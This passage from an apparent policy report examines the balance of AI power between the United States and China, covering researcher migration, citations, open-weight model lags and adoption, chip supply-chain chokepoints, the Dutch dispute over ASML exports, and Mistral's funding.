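Most researchers from China who were already working in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who came from China and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who left for China could be from about 5 to 17 per cent, which is still low given six years of tension between the two countries. An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who had completed AI doctorates in the United States by 2018 stayed for at least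 five years (*A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*).

These studies follow people who had already chosen America, so they miss students who never go there. They also count everyone equally, though a few returnees can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

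Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. More still arrive than leave, but the net gain in 2025 was less than a tenth of its 2022 peak.

The same data show how many researchers work outside the two leading countries. The data exclude China and cover people identified by visible work such as papers and models.

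| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 |
| India | 50,460 |
| Germany | 48,520 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 |
| Canada | 31,450 |
| France | 18,820 |

The ten European countries in the data have about 165,000 AI researchers, three-quarters of the American number, although Europe's private AI investment is only 7 per cent of America's. The coverage looks uneven, since the data show more researchers in Singapore than in either Japan or South Korea. But Europe's count would have to be about ten times too high, relative to America's, for the gap in researchers to be as large as the gap in investment.

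### Papers, citations and patents

China publishes more AI research than any other country. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8 per cent of AI papers in 2024 to China, compared with 11.1 per cent to Europe, 7.6 per cent to India and 7.3 per cent to the United States. The database had no country for 39 per cent of papers, and leaving those out raises China's share to 29 per cent and India's to 12 per cent. A paper with authors in two countries counts in full towards both countries' totals.

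Even a perfect count of AI papers would be weak evidence of a country's AI capability. India published slightly more of them than the United States in 2024, but few people would say it is ahead in AI. The number of papers depends on how many academics a country has and how strongly their employers reward publication. Companies made over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025 but produced only 11 per cent of AI papers in 2024. The leading American developers also now keep many details of their training methods secret.

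Citations are a better measure of influence. China received 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024, Europe 19.5 per cent and the United States 12.6 per cent. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the United States contributed to 64 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41. These counts are probably the best evidence in the publication record that China has caught up in quality as well as quantity. But companies contributed to only six of the 2024 papers, down from 17 in 2021, so the list reflects less and less of the work behind frontier models.

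Patents show an even wider gap between volume and influence. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12 per cent. Among AI patents granted since 2010, however, US patents received 52 per cent of the citations from later patents and Chinese patents 30 per cent. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, so the citation shares are also hard to interpret.

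Conferences select papers more strictly than most journals do. At a large AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32 per cent (The Star, *'Basically a Chinese racket'*, 2026). Both shares are far higher than in the count of all papers. In its analysis of NeurIPS 2025, AI World identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs, but also pointed to institutions in Europe, Canada and elsewhere in Asia, including Abu Dhabi's AI university.

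### Capital and talent compared

The two ratios used earlier to tell one pole from two give opposite answers for capital and talent.

| Measure | China relative to the United States | Next country relative to China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 4% | 48% (United Kingdom) |
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | 17% | 26% (United Kingdom) |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 89% | 34% (Australia) |

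In private investment for 2025, China looks more like a large middle power than a second pole. Its capital spending, at about 17 per cent of the American level, makes a stronger case, and Rhodium describes the United States and China as by far the largest players in the industry. In highly cited research, China is almost level with the United States, and other countries are well behind both. (The comparison treats Hong Kong separately from mainland China. It contributed to 15 of the 100 papers, one more than Australia.)

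Talent may help explain how Chinese developers stayed within about half a year of the frontier until the summer of 2026 with a fraction of the money. Capable researchers can find cheaper ways to train models and are better at learning from other people's models, but they still need chips to run experiments.

Investment can also change faster than the supply of researchers. The four Chinese developers' fundraising rose about twentyfold within a year, and a fall in share prices could reverse that just as quickly. American spending has come to depend on lenders in a similar way. Educating a researcher takes most of a decade, so China's supply is likely to outlast a bad year in the markets. America's supply depends on people continuing to come from abroad, which its government can discourage fairly easily.

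Other countries that have AI researchers but little capital often lose those researchers. Among the countries in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, India had the largest net outflow of AI researchers and developers, followed by Canada. Germany also had a net outflow. All three have plenty of people who could work on advanced AI, but each attracted less than 2 per cent as much private AI investment as the United States, which was still gaining researchers.

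## The spread of open-weight models

Open weights let countries with AI researchers but little capital use frontier models that developers elsewhere have paid to train. The strongest open models are Chinese, though, so countries that use them to become independent of American companies might develop closer ties to China.

### What a country can do with the weights

A model's weights are a very large file. A ministry or company can download it from Hugging Face, the New York-based platform that hosts more open models than any other, and run the model on its own servers, so that patient records or court files stay on its premises.

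Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This costs far less than training from scratch. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage was largest for small models, so fine-tuning helps least near the frontier.

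Most importantly for polarity, nobody can take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order (Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*). Downloaded copies of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had published in April, would have kept working throughout.

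### What the weights leave out

A country still needs chips to run an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided into 896 "experts", of which it uses only 16 for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves much computation, but all the experts have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100 chips.

Most governments could afford 35 chips, but serving a whole population takes far more. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). People's Daily puts China's use of AI at more than 500 trillion tokens a day. At the same rate per person, a country of 60 million would need about 21 trillion a day. If that country rented the chips from an American cloud company, Washington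 could cut off its access, whoever had made the model.

A model's weights also don't show how to repeat the training that produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and code of its national model, but that model is far less capable than frontier models.

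Downloading a model also gives users no right to the next version, though Chinese developers have mostly kept publishing so far. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and in early November it released those of its new flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). Alibaba had long offered its largest models only as an online service, but in July it promised to publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI the same month.

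*Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that most Chinese laboratories, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the best model possible, and that they began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback. Publishing also lets a company that is short of chips reach customers by having its models run on other companies' chips. A developer with plenty of paying customers would have less reason to publish, and Moonshot already charges the larger companies that resell K3.

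### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI put the average lag behind the best closed models at three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026 Epoch AI found four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (Its seven-month average for the gap between the United States and China covers a longer period, going back to 2023.)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, which was 93 days on 3 December. For each open model, it counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days earlier. No open model has beaten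 K3.1 Pro since, so the lag has grown by a day every day.

On the same index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024. These figures do not show the lag growing, and K3.1 Pro weakens the case that the American releases of autumn 2026 had left Chinese developers well behind. But Artificial Analysis' main index also gave K3 a much shorter lag than Epoch's did, so the true lag is probably longer than Raschka's figure.

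The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (Clark).

| What the test measures | Date | Open models' lag |
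|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. It would be surprising if they did, since the other estimates don't show the gap closing steadily.

 

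All these comparisons involve some judgement. Few tests run open and closed models in the same set-up, and an untested model may have reached a given score first, as *How far behind are open models* points out. Like those of American and Chinese models, these comparisons also leave out models the public can't use yet. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an executive order gives the American government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A foreign government is therefore further behind the best model in American hands than the table implies.

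### Downloads, derivatives and traffic

The most common evidence for Chinese dominance in open models is a count of downloads from Hugging Face. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* describes a 2025 study that sorted downloads of popular new models by the developer's country. Chinese developers had 44.2 per cent, American ones 27.9 per cent and British ones 2.7 per cent. By Kupchan's test this is a bipolar pattern with China ahead, although about a fifth of the downloads had no identified country. Hugging Face's own figure for China in spring 2026 was 41 per cent.

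Download counts are a poor measure of use, however, because one copy can serve a million people, while an automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times without anyone using the model. The totals also mostly reflect small models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, reports that, where the size is known, models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that five small Qwen models had more downloads in December 2025 than all the models it tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Download shares are therefore weak evidence of who depends on Chinese frontier models.

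Derivatives, the models that people make from an existing one, are better evidence because making one takes at least some work. In its summer report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models; the Qwen count was 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models (Constellation Research). Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, was over 300,000. Many derivatives are only compressed or converted copies, so even Hugging Face's lower count overstates how many people have built something new.

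American developers rely on Chinese models too. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models they released with over 100 billion parameters were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones.

Traffic on model marketplaces comes closest to measuring use. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 November, their 29th consecutive week in first place, according to People's Daily. In July the six most popular models there were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh (Long (龙), in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*). But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run models on their own servers. The traffic to Chinese models there, about 17 trillion tokens a day, is about 3 per cent of the tokens People's Daily says China uses. Tokens also measure volume, so a cheap model doing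 simple work can rank above an expensive one doing more valuable work.

Country-level evidence on who adopts the models is scarcer. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States refer to Chinese open models at similar rates. Developers in both countries also took up new open models at similar speeds, although growth levelled off sooner in the United States. American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models without disclosing it. Legal and political worries may also keep those models out of many American products.

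### Spreading capability or extending China's reach

On one reading of this evidence, open weights weaken both poles. Developers keep little control over a model once they have published it. Other companies, for example, took most of the traffic for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. Independent developers, many of whom adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022 (Hugging Face (2026)). Strong open models also limit what closed developers can charge. Interconnects argues that this leaves the American laboratories with less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them, though it doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming enormously valuable.

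ORF Middle East, a think tank, thinks Chinese open models are already good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price of American models. It advises middle powers to plan how they would leave any supplier instead of committing to one.

The opposing view is that the spread of Chinese models extends China's power. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other. Cheap models spread quickly through factories, warehouses and robots, and using them there provides practical experience that American developers can't easily match. The display maker BOE, for example, built a model on top of a Chinese open model and uses it to find and repair defects on its production lines.

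This loop works mainly inside China, though. A German factory that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither data nor money. Foreign adoption would give China lasting influence only if adopters came to depend on something they can't easily replace, such as Chinese technical standards, cloud services or chips. Jin and colleagues compare open models to Android, which gathered many companies around one platform, and note that Chinese policy documents connect open AI with standards and common interfaces.

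Seeing whether adopters switch when a better model appears elsewhere would help to distinguish between the two readings. They have switched before. American developers led in downloads until 2025, when Chinese developers overtook them. Companies increasingly send each task to whichever model can do it most cheaply. The American company Cursor built its Composer coding model on a large Chinese model without joining any Chinese bloc.

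Download rankings also change somewhat slowly. By August 2026, no model released that year had reached Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded (The AI Wire, *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026), and Interconnects expected that erasing Qwen's lead would take at least a year.

The American and European developers Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral released well-received open models in autumn 2026. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open model, which is about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. If Western models catch up and developers still keep building on Qwen, the case for lasting Chinese influence will be stronger.

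Foreign users of Chinese models would be much harder to describe as uncommitted if they also started buying Chinese chips to run them. Among leading models on Hugging Face whose training hardware is known, most were trained on Nvidia chips. Nvidia accounts for 41.6 per cent of all leading models, and about half give no information about their hardware (ifeng's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026)). Chinese developers can sometimes do without Nvidia. The food-delivery company Meituan, for example, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips (Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026)). For now, the evidence suggests that users are switching freely between models more than it suggests allegiance to China.

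### The frontier premium

How much the spread of open-weight models matters depends on what a country loses by using the second-best model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". It describes four scenarios for middle powers, based on the size of this premium and the speed of AI progress.

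Open models currently come close to the best closed models on some tasks and fall far behind on others. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks, Fable 5 solved 70 per cent and the leading model 74 per cent. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 $13.41, so many customers would reasonably choose the open model. On a test of scientific work, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 per cent and most other open models below 10 per cent. A country that wanted AI mainly for research would lose a lot of capability by relying on open weights.

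An older model is good enough for some purposes even when a much better one exists. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Hacking is one of the fields where open models are furthest behind, but a government or criminal group could still do real damage with this ability.

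If frontier models are only slightly better than open-weight ones, neither Washington nor Beijing can withhold much from other countries. The US and China may still be the only countries training frontier models, but others can use nearly equivalent ones and switch suppliers when they like. This would be a loose form of bipolarity, in which the popularity of Chinese developers would give Beijing little power over their users.

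A large premium would give the United States much more leverage. In "Chokepoint World", a scenario described by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, progress is fast, compute brings dramatic gains, and American laboratories learn to block distillation. The gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly, and the United States restricts access to its best models. Countries without access would have to rely on open models, many of them Chinese. China could then gain users abroad even as it fell too far behind the United States to count as a second pole.

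## Who controls the supply chain

Countries that download open-weight models still need chips to run them, and no country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself. American companies design most of them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them with Dutch machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. If any of these suppliers stopped work, American AI companies would soon run short of new chips, and some could hurt China as well. Liu's argument that power in AI is decentralised depends largely on whether the suppliers' home countries can use that leverage.

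### From design to finished chip

Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI processors. Three companies, the two largest of them American, sell 74 per cent of the specialised software engineers use to lay out AI chips. Both figures come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of the whole supply chain.

A factory then prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It builds up the circuits in layers by projecting patterns of light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Nikon and Canon in Japan make older kinds of lithography equipment.

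Japan is strongest in materials. Five companies supply 90 per cent of silicon wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. Japanese companies also lead in the light-sensitive coatings that record the printed pattern. Japan restricted exports of these coatings, among other chemicals, in its 2019 dispute with South Korea.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors themselves. A 2021 CSET report, cited by Akimitsu, put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip fabrication at 92 per cent. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably somewhat lower now.

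TSMC also does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make essentially all HBM. South Korea's SK Hynix has about 57 per cent of the market, while South Korea's Samsung and the US company Micron have slightly over a fifth each.

The bottleneck in AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. It estimates that in the second half of 2025 the four companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 11 per cent of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and computers use those wafers too.

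This shift gave South Korea's memory makers more leverage, even though TSMC still dominated packaging. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of what the four companies spent on chip components. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the ASML machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

### Concentration along the chain

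Akimitsu's main contribution is measuring every step on one scale, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For HBM, shares of 57%, 22% and 21% give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the "effective number" used earlier for compute, so HBM is as concentrated as a market with 2.4 equal suppliers.

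Akimitsu used official statistics where they existed and industry estimates elsewhere, and graded each figure for reliability. Akimitsu left small suppliers out of the sum where a source grouped them together, so the scores are lower limits. The index rises steeply from AI services to raw materials. It is about 1,150 for frontier model use on OpenRouter and 1,410 for cloud services, but 8,100 for advanced packaging and 9,804 for gallium, a metal used in some chips.

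Part of this rise occurs because Akimitsu counts companies for cloud services and chips but countries for minerals. In 2025 the index for developers of frontier models was about 490 by company but at least 4,040 by country, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. The table makes the same conversion from companies to countries for other steps, using Akimitsu's shares.

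| Step | Index by company | Index by country | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released | 490 | at least 4,040 | China, 48% |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | at least 3,969 | United States, at least 63% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 | South Korea, nearly 80% |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 | Taiwan, about 90% |
| EUV machines | 10,000 | 10,000 | Netherlands, 100% |
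| Rare-earth processing | – | 8,100 | China, 90% |
| Gallium production | – | 9,804 | China, 99% |

Concentration by country still rises along the chain, but it is already high for models and cloud services. For polarity, which country leads each step (the last column) matters more than how concentrated the step is (the index). The United States leads in cloud services and chip design, China leads in minerals, and South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands lead in the steps between.

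China has already used its position in minerals. In 2023 it made exporters of gallium and germanium apply for licences, and a year later it stopped sales of both metals to American buyers. Gallium then became much more expensive outside China, as Akimitsu notes. Higher prices do little harm by themselves, though, and the danger is that a factory can't get the input at any price. A small rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price would make the chip only 0.01 per cent more expensive to produce.

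China's dominance comes mostly from its refineries rather than its mineral deposits, so other countries could reduce it in time. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of its cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing processing of that ore and of zinc could yield five times as much gallium as is now produced. But new refineries take years to build, and an established producer can cut prices until a newcomer fails.

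The United States also buys ordinary industrial goods from China. *Chained to China* (2025), by USCC, the congressional commission that wrote *Two Loops*, estimates that China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which connect the chips in almost every electronic device. Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026) says that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use comes from China. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but argues that mineral reserves and pre-approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

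### Headquarters, factories and data centres

Companies in the AI supply chain are often headquartered in one country and produce in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers containing 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. For 47 countries and territories, it records which elements are supplied by companies headquartered there and which are produced there by companies of any nationality. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts production of only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts production of four, including chip assembly and testing.

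A government that hosts a company's headquarters has different options from one that hosts its factories. Vietnam can inspect or close a foreign company's factory, but can't easily make the owner build another. Liu and Turobov add that hosting either one doesn't prove that a government controls the company's activity.

The United States and China have companies with several positions in most or all of the 14 layers. Japan covers many layers more thinly, and most European countries have several positions in fewer layers. This supports two poles under Schweller's complete-portfolio rule. But the method counts each element once, so a country gets as much credit for a helium supplier as the Netherlands gets for EUV machines. The results therefore show how much of the chain a country covers, but they don't show whether it could stop the rest of the chain from operating.

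Governments may also overlook the leverage they have. Liu and Turobov checked 117 policy documents and found that four elements, including state investment and data governance, accounted for about a third of all references to elements. A third of the elements never appeared.

Data centres show the same difference between location and control. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, with investments worth $360 billion, to find out who operates each one. The operator matters because governments can claim authority over their own companies' activities abroad. Both the United States and China, for example, have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

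The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed their computing power, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
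| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Host country's own organisations, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another foreign country | 12% | close to 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

The American share of investment is 75 per cent among projects with a known operator, but could be from 48 to 84 per cent of the total, depending on who operates the rest. The Chinese share is probably an underestimate, because public information on data centres in China is scarce. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and include projects that developers may never have finished.

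Even so, the study weakens the argument that compute outside the United States and China belongs to a third group of independent states, because much of it is within reach of American law. Twenty-six countries had American data-centre operators but no Chinese ones, and eight had Chinese operators but no American ones. Only five, including Kenya and Saudi Arabia, had both, so few governments were hedging in their choice of operators at this stage.

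### Who would lose most from a disruption

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who did the analysis, traced chips through input–output tables and modelled a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

An input–output table records how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of each dollar of output on chips and 10 cents on electronic parts, and chips account for 30 per cent of the cost of those parts. The carmaker then depends on 5 cents' worth of chips, including 3 cents' worth inside the electronic parts. Economists extend the calculation through every tier of suppliers by multiplying final demand by (*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *A* is a matrix of each industry's purchases per dollar of output and *I* is the identity matrix. Many tables combine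 chips with other electronics, but OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer data that separate them.

Epoch AI's ratio covers all semiconductors, not just those used for AI. Much of China's exposure probably comes from its huge electronics industry, which puts imported chips into phones, computers and cars. Input–output tables also measure purchases in money, so they can understate the importance of a cheap input that has no substitute.

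For AI alone, the United States may well be more exposed than China to a conflict over Taiwan. American chip designers rely on TSMC, while Huawei, which American rules have cut off from TSMC, now relies mainly on Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the future of the American AI industry. Existing data centres would keep running, but growth in compute would slow abruptly. On the earlier estimates, the Nvidia and Google chips made in 2026 will more than double the world's compute from its level at the end of 2025.

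RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives responded to the loss of Taiwan's chips after a Chinese attempt at unification, and found few good short-term options. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand such a loss would have the upper hand. Epoch AI estimates that the United States could withstand it better than China, although a long disruption could remove most of the American advantage in compute.

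### Whether a chokepoint makes a pole

Taiwan could stop most American production of AI chips, and the Netherlands could eventually do much the same by withholding ASML's machines, spare parts and engineers. China's chipmakers depend on ASML too. If a pole is a state that the strongest powers have to plan around, Taiwan and the Netherlands both seem to qualify.

Foreign suppliers would find it very hard to cut off the United States. ASML's EUV machines use a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea are American allies. The suppliers would also lose their best customers. SK Hynix and Samsung, for example, could hardly replace the four American chip designers that buy most of the world's HBM.

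The suppliers have mostly followed American export rules, even at some cost. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American controls then closed most of that market, which is one reason Huawei is short of memory. Complying cost the suppliers less as American demand grew fast enough to absorb nearly all the HBM they could make, so the episode doesn't show what they would do if complying left them with unsold chips.

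Washington is still extending its control over foreign suppliers. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips also tightened limits on Chinese designers' access to foreign chip factories, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of controls on rented, smuggled and licensed chips would raise America's available compute in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. By 2030, the lead could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Foreign suppliers' cooperation therefore matters most in the next few years.

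The United States and its partners depend on each other. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States needs a coalition to match China's industrial scale. China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, which let its companies cut costs and fund larger investments. The US lead in compute is thus partly a coalition's achievement, even though Americans hold most of the chips. The dispute over ASML shows how much say the other members have over how the coalition treats China.

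### The Dutch limits on ASML

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* (Sterling and Alper, Reuters, June 2026) reports that the American and Dutch governments agree on keeping the most advanced tools from Chinese customers. They disagree about less advanced equipment, especially immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which project light through a thin film of water. Chipmakers can make fairly advanced chips with these machines by printing a layer in several passes, though this costs more. Existing rules restrict only some of ASML's exports of immersion machines to China, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026).

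The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would ban all of those exports and further limit the servicing of machines already in China. It puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill also covers Nikon and Canon, and its supporters want to stop China from buying foreign tools that American companies can't sell there (CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also targets Chinese toolmakers such as SMEE and Kingsemi, on the grounds that they should not benefit from American or allied components.

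The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to object to the bill. On the same trip he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. By August, Dutch media were reporting that Washington would press for a near-total ban on ASML's sales to China (TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026)).

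The Dutch government hardened its language in November, describing the bill's reach over ASML as unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. That article appeared in the Chinese state-owned Global Times and relays a Reuters report.

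The Netherlands has not yet successfully refused an American demand in this dispute, because the bill had not become law by late November. It is defending ASML's freedom to sell to China, not threatening to withhold machines from the United States. Its plan relies on larger European countries and, if that fails, on American restraint, as one would expect from a middle power with a valuable asset. If Congress drops the bill or exempts ASML, the Dutch will have shown that control of a chokepoint can give a country influence over the details of American policy. If Congress passes it and ASML complies, the Dutch will seem to have little influence even over those details.

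A complete ban would also use up much of the leverage that ASML gives the Netherlands and its allies over China. Losing the parts and engineers that keep their machines running would hurt Chinese factories badly at first. But Chinese toolmakers would gain a home market without their strongest competitor, and once they made good enough machines, the Netherlands and the United States could no longer threaten to cut off China's supply.

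## Europe and the United Kingdom

ASML gives the Netherlands bargaining power, but to be a pole, Europe would need its own frontier models and enough compute under its control to train them. So far it has one notable developer of general-purpose models, the French company Mistral, and plans for large amounts of compute. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in the United Kingdom, but an American company owns it.

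### Mistral

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, this was the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung led the round with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes the fund as the European Commission's. ASML led the previous round, and Nvidia is also a shareholder.

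Even a record European funding round is small by the standards of frontier AI companies. DeepSeek was raising more than three times as much in October, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in early 2025.

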